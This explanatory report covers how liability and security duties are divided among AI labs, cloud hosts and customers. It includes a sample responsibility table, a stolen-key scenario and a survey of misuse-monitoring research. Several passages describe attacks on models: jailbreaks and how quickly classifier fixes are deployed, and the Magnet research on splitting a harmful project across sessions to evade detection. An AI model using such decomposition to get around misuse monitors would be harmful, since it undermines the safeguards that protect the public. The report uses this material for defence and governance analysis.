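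AWS can discontinue Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, at any time. AWS has to warn customers only where practicable, so they shouldn't count on the usual 12 months' notice.

The differences may be larger for OpenAI's models. Direct customers get the output indemnity, which had no cap in the 2025 agreement. Customers that buy GPT-5.6 Sol through Bedrock accept a separate vendor licence and should check whether it includes the indemnity. The gpt-oss models have an open-source licence with no indemnity, and AWS hasn't put them on its own indemnity list.

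Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend customers of OpenAI's models on Azure against copyright claims over the output, provided they keep required safeguards in place. Google announced similar protection that year for its own generative AI, covering training data and output. Neither promise necessarily extends to Claude on the same cloud. Anthropic sells Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so a customer there would turn to Anthropic first for such protection.

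### A hypothetical $30 million loss

Suppose an American insurance company spends $2 million a year on Claude through Bedrock. A failure in its AI system leads to thousands of mistaken payments, which cost $30 million to correct. Suppose also that the published terms apply and that the full cost counts as direct loss. This last assumption favours the insurer, because Anthropic and AWS both exclude lost profits entirely.

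The lower half of the table covers claims by other people. It assumes that the claim succeeds in full, and it leaves out legal costs.

| What happened | Anthropic pays | AWS pays | Insurer bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **The insurer's own loss** | | | |
| The insurer configured its system badly | $0 | $0 | $30 million |
| AWS ran the service carelessly | $0 | Up to $2 million | At least $28 million |
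| Anthropic supplied a faulty model | Up to $2 million | $0 | At least $28 million |
| AWS and Anthropic were both at fault | Up to $2 million | Up to $2 million | At least $26 million |
| **Somebody else's claim for $30 million** | | | |
| A publisher sues the insurer because Claude copied its text, and Anthropic's indemnity applies | $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| An injured person sues the insurer over a failure by Anthropic | Up to $2 million | $0 | At least $28 million |
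| An injured person sues AWS over the insurer's use of Claude | $0 | $0 | $30 million |
| An injured person sues Anthropic over use that broke its usage policy | $0 | $0 | $30 million |
| An injured person sues Anthropic over use that followed its rules | $30 million | $0 | $0 |

When Anthropic or AWS alone is at fault, the insurer recovers at most a fifteenth of its own loss, and possibly less. Both companies supply their services "as is", and Anthropic specifically declines to guarantee that Claude's output is accurate, so the insurer might struggle to show that Anthropic broke any promise. AWS's cap depends on what the insurer paid AWS for the service that caused the loss. AWS could argue that most of the $2 million was the price of Anthropic's model, which would make its cap much lower.

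The cap also depends on timing. If the loss came one month after the insurer started, the cap would be only about $167,000, the amount it had paid by then. With a Mistral model, the cap would be €10,000 no matter how much the insurer had spent.

The bottom half of the table shows why indemnities matter more than caps. In the copyright case, Anthropic's indemnity moves the whole $30 million from the insurer to Anthropic. The insurer's indemnity to AWS puts the same amount on the insurer, whose cap doesn't apply to indemnities. That result isn't certain if AWS was negligent too, because many American courts require very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

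Some contracts lift the cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. AWS does this for customers in the EU, so an insurer there could in principle recover all $30 million if it proved either one. OpenAI's 2025 agreement did the same for all customers. The 2026 version keeps a cap of twelve months' payments, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary that doesn't list the exceptions. Neither AWS nor Anthropic has a general exception for gross negligence for American customers, though a cap can't limit liability where the law forbids it.

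The insurer could need two cases to prove who was at fault. Disputes with AWS in the United States normally go to the American Arbitration Association, while disputes with Anthropic go to a different arbitration body, in San Francisco. The insurer could lose both cases if AWS blamed the model in one and Anthropic blamed the hosting in the other.

A customer of this size can try to negotiate a higher cap, but even a cap of five years' fees for security failures would raise the maximum to only $10 million, a third of the loss. The insurer would need its own insurance for the rest, or a system that prevents the model from making thousands of payments before anyone checks them.

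### When the injured person has signed nothing

Suppose the retailer's assistant tells a shopper how to make a poisonous gas, and the shopper uses it on a neighbour. The neighbour never agreed to these liability limits, so they don't apply to her. She can't sue under the contracts either, since AWS's agreement gives no rights to outsiders except those its indemnities cover. The shopper is plainly liable but may be in prison with no money, so the neighbour's lawyer will seek compensation from the retailer, AWS and Anthropic.

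To win a negligence claim, she would generally have to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. Courts are reluctant to hold a business responsible for a stranger's crime unless the crime was foreseeable. Anthropic would find it hard to call this kind of misuse unforeseeable, because it publishes reports on misuse and builds classifiers to stop it. That work would also help it argue that it took reasonable care.

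Causation may be harder to prove. Household cleaners already carry warnings about which ones not to mix, so a court might find that the shopper would have succeeded without the assistant. The neighbour's case would be much stronger if the model had solved problems that most amateurs can't. She would also need a record of the conversation, and if nobody logged it, the only copy could be on the shopper's phone.

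Product liability focuses on whether a product was unsafe, so the victim may not have to prove carelessness. In the United States, though, a claim about a product's design often depends on whether a safer design was reasonably available, which raises many of the same arguments as a claim of carelessness. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

An important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a mother whose son had killed himself. The company runs Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in the app to proceed. She also allowed claims against Google, which had allegedly contributed technology to the app and supplied cloud computing. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company was liable.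 The ruling still shows that courts won't necessarily free hosts of responsibility for what runs on their machines. But Google allegedly had unusually close ties to Character.AI's founders and technology, and a host with an ordinary customer would be in a stronger position.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is clearer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product, even if people use it only through the cloud. A victim doesn't have to prove negligence, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

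Under the directive, the retailer could be liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, and Anthropic as the manufacturer of a component. AWS's liability is less certain, but the directive also covers digital services that a product needs to work, which might include running the model. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can't use a contract to limit what they owe her.

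Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This should help a victim who can't see inside Claude or Bedrock, though it may help less if nobody stored the conversation. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the victim has shown that it is likely.

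The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use only for work. It would not cover the insurer's $30 million. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

Even a successful claim may leave the cost with the wrong company. Suppose the neighbour recovers €3 million from the retailer for a defect in Claude. The retailer can seek a contribution from Anthropic, but the cap in their contract may limit how much it gets back. If the retailer spent €20,000 on Claude in the past year, it could bear nearly all of the €3 million. The directive would have protected the victim but put little pressure on Anthropic, which could have fixed the defect.

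### Should the party best able to prevent harm pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. On Bedrock, this would often mean that Anthropic pays for harm from a weak classifier, AWS for harm from a stolen login key like the one used in the Storm-0558 attack, and the retailer for harm from a password left on a public website. Each company would then have a financial reason to do the work that only it can do well.

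The published contracts depart from this principle when they make customers pay for failures they can't see or fix. But the labs already accept the principle for copyright. Anthropic chose Claude's training data and the customer can't inspect it, so Anthropic covers the claims that result. The customer can't inspect or repair Anthropic's classifiers either, which is a good reason for Anthropic to also cover customers for harm caused by a known weakness in them that it failed to fix in a reasonable time.

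Labs and hosts have a serious argument for keeping some cap. A single flaw can affect every customer on the same day, so an insurer can't average out the losses as it does with car accidents across millions of drivers. If 1,000 customers each lost $30 million, the total would be $30 billion. A lab with unlimited liability would have to raise its prices, refuse risky customers such as hospitals, or face bankruptcy, which might leave the victims unpaid anyway. The retailer also knows far more than Anthropic about what its assistant does and who uses it. These reasons justify a limit, but not necessarily one of a year's fees, since the damage an AI system can do has little to do with its price.

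The harder objection is that the parties share control. Suppose Anthropic learns of a jailbreak on Monday and sends AWS a new classifier on Wednesday. On Thursday, a criminal uses the jailbreak through the account of a customer that had turned off its own filters. AWS installs the classifier on Friday. Anthropic could have worked faster, AWS could have installed the fix sooner, and the customer's filters might have stopped the request. Each company holds some of the evidence and has a reason to present it selectively. If the rule were that the best-placed party pays, each company would bring its own expert witness, and it would take a long trial to decide which party that was.

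The contract should settle, before any incident, when liability passes from one company to the other. Anthropic and AWS could agree, for example, that AWS has 24 hours to install an urgent classifier. Anthropic would bear any loss before it delivers a working classifier, AWS would bear any loss after the 24 hours run out, and they would divide any loss in between, perhaps equally. Each company should record when it did its part, and a company that can't produce that record should pay as if it had been late. A victim shouldn't have to wait while the companies argue over the dates. She could recover from whichever company is legally liable and able to pay.

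## Drawing up and testing a responsibility table

A contract can make AWS pay for installing a classifier late only if the companies agreed beforehand that AWS would install it and by when. A responsibility table records such agreements, with a row for each duty. Several organisations have published frameworks for drawing one up, mostly by adapting the shared responsibility models that cloud companies use for ordinary computing. These frameworks are a good source of duties to include, but all four discussed here need changes to fit a frontier model on another company's cloud.

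### Whom the published frameworks cover

Microsoft divides an AI service into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Microsoft has the most responsibility for a finished product such as Copilot and the least when a customer runs its own model on rented machines. Whoever runs the platform has to safeguard the weights and filter harmful prompts and outputs. Microsoft's 2026 slides also list model theft among the platform's risks.

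This responsibility model has only two parties, "you" and either Microsoft or an unnamed "AI provider". That is adequate for OpenAI's models on Azure, which Microsoft runs and filters. For Claude in Foundry, the customer has to work out which of the provider's tasks fall to Anthropic and which to Microsoft. Companies building AI agents should also read Microsoft's separate responsibility model for agents.

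Google Cloud thinks that dividing tasks doesn't do enough for customers, so it offers "shared fate". It promises secure starting configurations, firm advice and a route to cyber insurance from Munich Re and Allianz. The configurations would help with the unsafe defaults that contributed to the older cloud breaches. Google also admits that responsibilities for managing incidents "aren't easily defined".

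Google Cloud's advice on AI does little to define these responsibilities. *Best Practices for Securely Deploying AI on Google Cloud* (Chuvakin and Urena) lists model theft as a threat but leaves logging, monitoring and incident response to customers. In its guidance on Vertex AI, Google Cloud tells customers to report incidents to Google "as necessary" but sets no deadline. Neither document sets out a role for an outside lab such as Anthropic.

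The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit, includes the lab in its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), which has five roles: model provider (the lab), cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider (which runs the platform that connects models to businesses), application provider and AI customer. The current version has 247 controls, including some for protecting model weights (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) lists nine categories of threat, which include model theft but not misuse by a customer.

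The most useful rule is that every activity should have "exactly one accountable party". It comes from the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. The framework has eight roles, including model serving, which a buyer could use to record who runs each of the two Claude services on AWS.

CoSAI leaves this role out of its detailed responsibility tables. It makes the lab accountable for the model's safety and security systems and gives the cloud company a supporting part. On Bedrock, Anthropic would then be accountable for classifiers running on machines it can't access. CoSAI also breaks its own rule by naming two accountable parties for three of its five layers in its list of required evidence, and by having two companies share accountability for the most autonomous agents.

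| Framework | Parties | Misuse by the customer | Theft of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model | The customer, and Microsoft or another AI provider | Filters for harmful prompts and outputs, but no duty to investigate the customer | A duty of whoever runs the platform |
| Google Cloud's shared fate | The customer and Google | The customer monitors its own applications | A threat in Google's AI guidance, with no role for an outside lab |
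| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Five roles, including lab and cloud host | Not a threat category, though individual controls may touch on it | A threat category, with controls on protecting weights |
| CoSAI's framework | Eight roles, including lab, model server and platform | The customer monitors its own staff's use of AI tools | Appears only in an example |

All four are mainly about the customer's own security. CoSAI's approach to monitoring works well when an employee pastes secrets into a chatbot, because the employer wants to know, but it offers no protection when the employer is running a fraud. AWS customers have even less to start from because, according to CoSAI, AWS had no published responsibility model for AI in May 2026, although AWS does apply its older division between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud to Bedrock.

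### A table for an invented bank

Suppose a bank builds an AI agent to handle card payment disputes. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the transaction and can refund up to $200 without asking anyone. It uses a Fable model on Bedrock, so AWS runs the model and stores the conversations, and Anthropic can't see them. Anthropic has one of CSA's five roles, and AWS and the bank have two each.

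In the table below, the host is AWS and the lab is Anthropic. The assignments and deadlines are invented, and neither company has agreed to them. The substitute steps in when the accountable party misses its deadline or can't act.

| Duty | Accountable | Evidence it needs | Power to act | Deadline | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the bank's use of the model | Host | Company records and stated purpose | Refuse or limit access | Before the first request | Lab, by refusing a licence |
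| Limit what the agent can do | Bank | List of the agent's tools, test results | Remove a tool or lower the refund limit | Before launch and after each change | Bank's payments desk, by blocking refunds |
| Stop a malfunctioning agent | Bank | Live record of the agent's actions | Automatic off switch | Ten seconds from the alarm | Bank's payments desk, by blocking refunds |
| Write a fix for a jailbreak | Lab | The report and working examples | Release a new classifier | 24 hours from confirming a serious case | Host, by blocking the affected kind of request |
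| Install the fix | Host | The new classifier and a test for it | Change the serving software | 24 hours from delivery | Lab, by ordering the model's withdrawal |
| Detect misuse over many requests | Host | Stored conversations and account records | Flag a key or an account | Two hours from the first suspicious request | Bank, from its own logs |
| Tell the bank about a suspicious key | Host | The alert and the key's identifier | Email the bank's security team | 30 minutes from the alert | Host's duty manager |
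| Cancel a stolen key | Bank | The notice, and a list of keys and their users | Cancel the key | Acknowledge within 24 hours, then cancel within one | Host, by suspending the key |
| Act against the bank if it is the wrongdoer | Host | Stored conversations and account records | Suspend the bank without warning | Four hours from confirming misuse | Lab, by ordering suspension under its own terms |
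| Protect the host's copy of the weights | Host | Access records and attestation reports | Cut off access or shut down machines | Continuous, with a warning to the lab within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion | Lab, by withholding decryption keys if it controls them |
| Pay an injured outsider | Bank | The claim and each company's record of when it acted | Pay, then recover a share from any company at fault | 60 days from a settlement or judgment | Bank's insurer |

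Most duties fall to the host because it runs the model and has the records. If the bank moved the agent to Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would have to take over the duties in the detection and installation rows. So the table has to name the product as well as the companies, and it has to be redrawn when the product changes.

The agent's off switch has to work automatically. CoSAI's sample table has an incident commander halting an agent within about ten seconds of a safety violation, but very few people could read an alarm and decide that quickly. CoSAI's advice on testing is better. For an agent that works alone except in unusual cases, as this one does, it recommends testing the off switch every month or after each new deployment.

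The payment row is the most debatable. Having the bank pay first gives a victim one company to approach, but liability caps could leave the bank paying the host's or the lab's share. The bank shouldn't accept that row without negotiating higher caps. The table doesn't change any company's legal duties.

### A stolen key at 11 p.m.

On a weeknight, a thief finds one of the bank's access keys in a file that an engineer left on a public website. The key gives access to the model but not to the bank's payment system. At 11 p.m. the thief starts using Claude to look for weaknesses in other companies' networks.

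AWS's monitoring system flags a key that is normally used for card disputes but is now being used to send questions about network intrusion. An analyst confirms the alert at 1 a.m., and AWS emails the bank at 1:30. The bank's security team starts work at 8, reads the email, finds out which program uses the key, and cancels the key at 9.

| Stage | Draft table | Revised table |
| --- | --- | --- |
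| Detection by the host | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Notice from the host to the bank | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Wait for the bank to respond | 6.5 hours | 0.25 hours |
| Suspension or cancellation of the key | 1 hour | 0.25 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 3 hours |

The handover from the host to the bank took 6.5 of the ten hours, although nobody missed a deadline. The bank had 24 hours to acknowledge the message, the same time AWS gives customers to acknowledge an abuse report. If every company had used all the time the draft allowed, the thief would have had the key for 27.5 hours.

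Giving the host a telephone number to call would save far more time than making the detector twice as fast, which would save only one hour. Under the revised table, the host phones an on-call engineer at the bank at 1.30 a.m. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the host must suspend that one key within the next 15 minutes, so the thief loses access by 2 a.m. At 300 requests an hour, the thief would make about 900 requests instead of 3,000.

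Only the waiting time has changed; the bank is still accountable for cancelling the key, and the host is still the substitute. The host also suspends the key rather than deleting it, so the bank can switch it back on in the morning if the traffic turns out to be legitimate, such as an engineer's security test.

If the host suspended this key by mistake, some card disputes would wait until morning, which most customers would barely notice. The mistake would do more harm if the same key also served a system that blocks fraudulent payments overnight. The bank should give each program its own key and tell the host in advance which keys it can't suspend without first reaching a person. Those keys need tighter limits on what they can do, because a thief would have longer to use them.

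After the change, detection takes two of the three remaining hours, so it is the next stage to improve. Some of that delay might come from batching, for example if the detector examines stored conversations once an hour. The host could check a key more often when the subject of its requests suddenly changes or requests start arriving at unusual times.

### Two owners, or one who can't see the logs

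Suppose the bank's lawyers rewrite the row on cancelling stolen keys so that the host and the bank are jointly accountable. At 1.30 a.m., the host's analyst sees the bank's name in the row and leaves the decision to the bank, which knows its own staff. The bank's night desk sees the host's name and assumes that the host has already suspended the key. Neither suspends it, so the thief keeps using it even though two companies are watching.

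The response can also go wrong if both companies act. The host suspends the stolen key, and the bank's software treats the failure as an outage and automatically issues a new one. If the thief is also inside the bank's systems, he can take that key too. If one company had been accountable, it would have known to turn off the automatic replacement first.

Several companies can contribute to one failure and still have separate rows in the table. CoSAI gives the example of an attacker whose instructions trick a chatbot into revealing personal data. The lab is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks, and the platform for keeping customers' systems separate from one another. The application developer is responsible for the chatbot's access to the data, and the organisation using the chatbot for classifying the data properly. Each can fix its own part without waiting for the others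 to accept blame.

A different problem arises when the accountable party lacks the records it needs. Suppose the table makes the lab accountable for detecting misuse, since Anthropic knows more than AWS about how people abuse Claude. If Anthropic couldn't see the conversations, it would learn of the stolen key only when AWS, the bank or a victim told it, so the two-hour deadline would be meaningless. The bank would have the same problem if it were accountable but had left Bedrock's prompt logging off.

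Before signing the table, the bank should ask each accountable party to retrieve one real record late at night, using the staff on duty then. Each should also perform the action in its row on a test account. A company might have excellent logs but find that the only employee with permission to suspend a key is unavailable at night.

The revised stolen-key procedure assumes that the bank is a victim. The separate row for a dishonest bank lets the host cut the bank off before explaining why. The host should keep the evidence and have a second employee confirm it, because cutting off an honest bank could do serious damage.

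### What outside checks can prove

AWS can tell the bank that it watches for stolen keys, but the bank can't inspect AWS's monitoring system. Most buyers will first receive an audit report, usually a SOC 2 Type II, which is an independent accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The auditor might check a sample of former employees to see whether the host promptly removed their access to the weights. This is useful evidence, but if misuse detection is outside the report's scope, a host could pass without an auditor checking whether its detector catches misuse.

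CSA runs its own scheme, STAR for AI. Bregkou describes Level 1 as a self-assessment and Level 2 as a third-party audit, and the accompanying questionnaire has 320 questions. A completed Level 1 questionnaire can help the bank find missing duties, but it isn't independent evidence because the company answers the questions about itself.

Attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report, could confirm each time a machine starts that the host is serving the model with the software the lab approved, but it can't establish that somebody at the bank answers the phone. It would particularly help customers of resellers, who, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out, can't otherwise verify which model they are getting.

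To test the table, the companies have to practise together. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident. CoSAI recommends these exercises, along with tests of how suppliers coordinate, in the third month of its 90-day implementation phase. Tabletop exercises are good for finding a missing telephone number or two people who each think the other is in charge, but they measure delays poorly because everyone is awake and expecting the question.

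A live exercise would be more informative. With the host's permission, a tester could use one of the bank's keys at 11 p.m. without telling the people on duty, and record when each stage finished. After somebody reports that the key is off, the tester should send another request to confirm that it fails. A large bank can probably persuade AWS to take part, but a garden retailer can't. AWS should therefore run the exercise with a sample of small customers and give the rest a summary of the results.

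Planted misuse could help settle how long to store conversations, and it can also test the host's detector. The lab and the host have to approve the planted campaigns in writing, or the customer helping with the test could lose its account. Only a few people at each company should know the test dates.

If the host caught all 20 campaigns in a random sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 campaigns with no misses. Either result would apply only to the kinds of attack the auditor imitated. The auditor should also count false alarms on honest traffic, because a detector that flagged everyone would also catch every campaign.

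The companies can test how well the weights are protected in a similar way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice calls for labs to use independent testing and simulated attacks to secure their models. On Bedrock, the testers could try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights, so that a successful attack would expose the weakness without releasing the model. A failed attempt would show only that this team couldn't steal the file in the time it had.

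### Research on monitoring and on cloud intermediaries

The idea that AI services should watch for misuse by their customers is older than ChatGPT. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) used facial recognition as its example. It suggested that a provider could look for very high request rates, large crowds in images or repeated searches for the same person, all of which might indicate surveillance. It also proposed comparing each customer's behaviour with their past behaviour and with that of other customers. Providers already collect some of this data for billing.

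That approach suits the stolen-key case well. The time of day, the internet address and the number of requests could all reveal that someone other than the bank's agent was using the key, without anyone reading a prompt. It would be much less useful for detecting a dishonest bank whose traffic had looked the same since its first day as a customer.

Javadi and colleagues also gave a reason a host might refuse the detection row. European law protected some online services from liability for illegal material as long as they didn't know about it, so a provider might prefer to "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act has since reduced this problem by protecting companies that investigate voluntarily and in good faith, though it is unclear how far this protection covers a company running an AI model. The researchers also noted that privacy law may require a provider to get people's explicit consent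 before processing their sensitive data, but the provider may not know whose data it has until it has processed it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on what cloud companies could do for governments. It argues that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. It concludes that a cloud company could probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the customer was using. Finding out what data the customer was training on would require access to the customer's code and data.

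They excluded ready-made model services such as Bedrock from their definition but noted that the same roles might still help there. The roles fit these services imperfectly because a host that runs another lab's model can see prompts and outputs. That access makes it a more capable monitor than a company that only rents out machines, but also a greater threat to privacy.

Heim and colleagues expected their rules to have only a limited effect on competition because they would apply to a small number of very large customers. That is less reassuring when those customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with them. A host with the power to verify and punish needs its own supervisor. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is conceptual, and they didn't test it on a working cloud service.

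Later research has tested parts of the monitoring. *Magnet* (2026) describes attackers who split a harmful project, such as building a phishing kit, into tasks that look innocent in separate sessions. The paper demonstrates the technique on nine models and introduces a way to detect it by tracking what a user accumulates over time. But the detection method follows a single user ID and assumes that the attacker won't spread the work over several accounts.

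Outsiders know even less about the systems that labs use themselves. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared several specialised monitoring products on single prompts, but it had no access to the in-house systems of companies such as Anthropic and found no public evaluation of them. Nobody outside these companies can therefore say whether the two-hour detection deadline in the bank's table is realistic.

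*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, one of whom argued that the company deploying an AI system should be primarily responsible for privacy because only that company has a direct, continuing relationship with the users. This is a reasonable argument for giving the bank some of the rows, but a survey of opinions doesn't measure how well anyone carries out these responsibilities.

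No published study appears to have measured how well a complete division of responsibility between lab, host and customer works in practice. The closest real figure may be the gap of about 36 minutes between Anthropic's and AWS's notices when they withdrew Fable in June. It covers only one handover, on a night when senior people at both companies were presumably paying attention. Live exercises would give better figures because each one would time every handover. A financial supervisor could collect those times from many banks and publish the averages without revealing to thieves which banks respond slowest.
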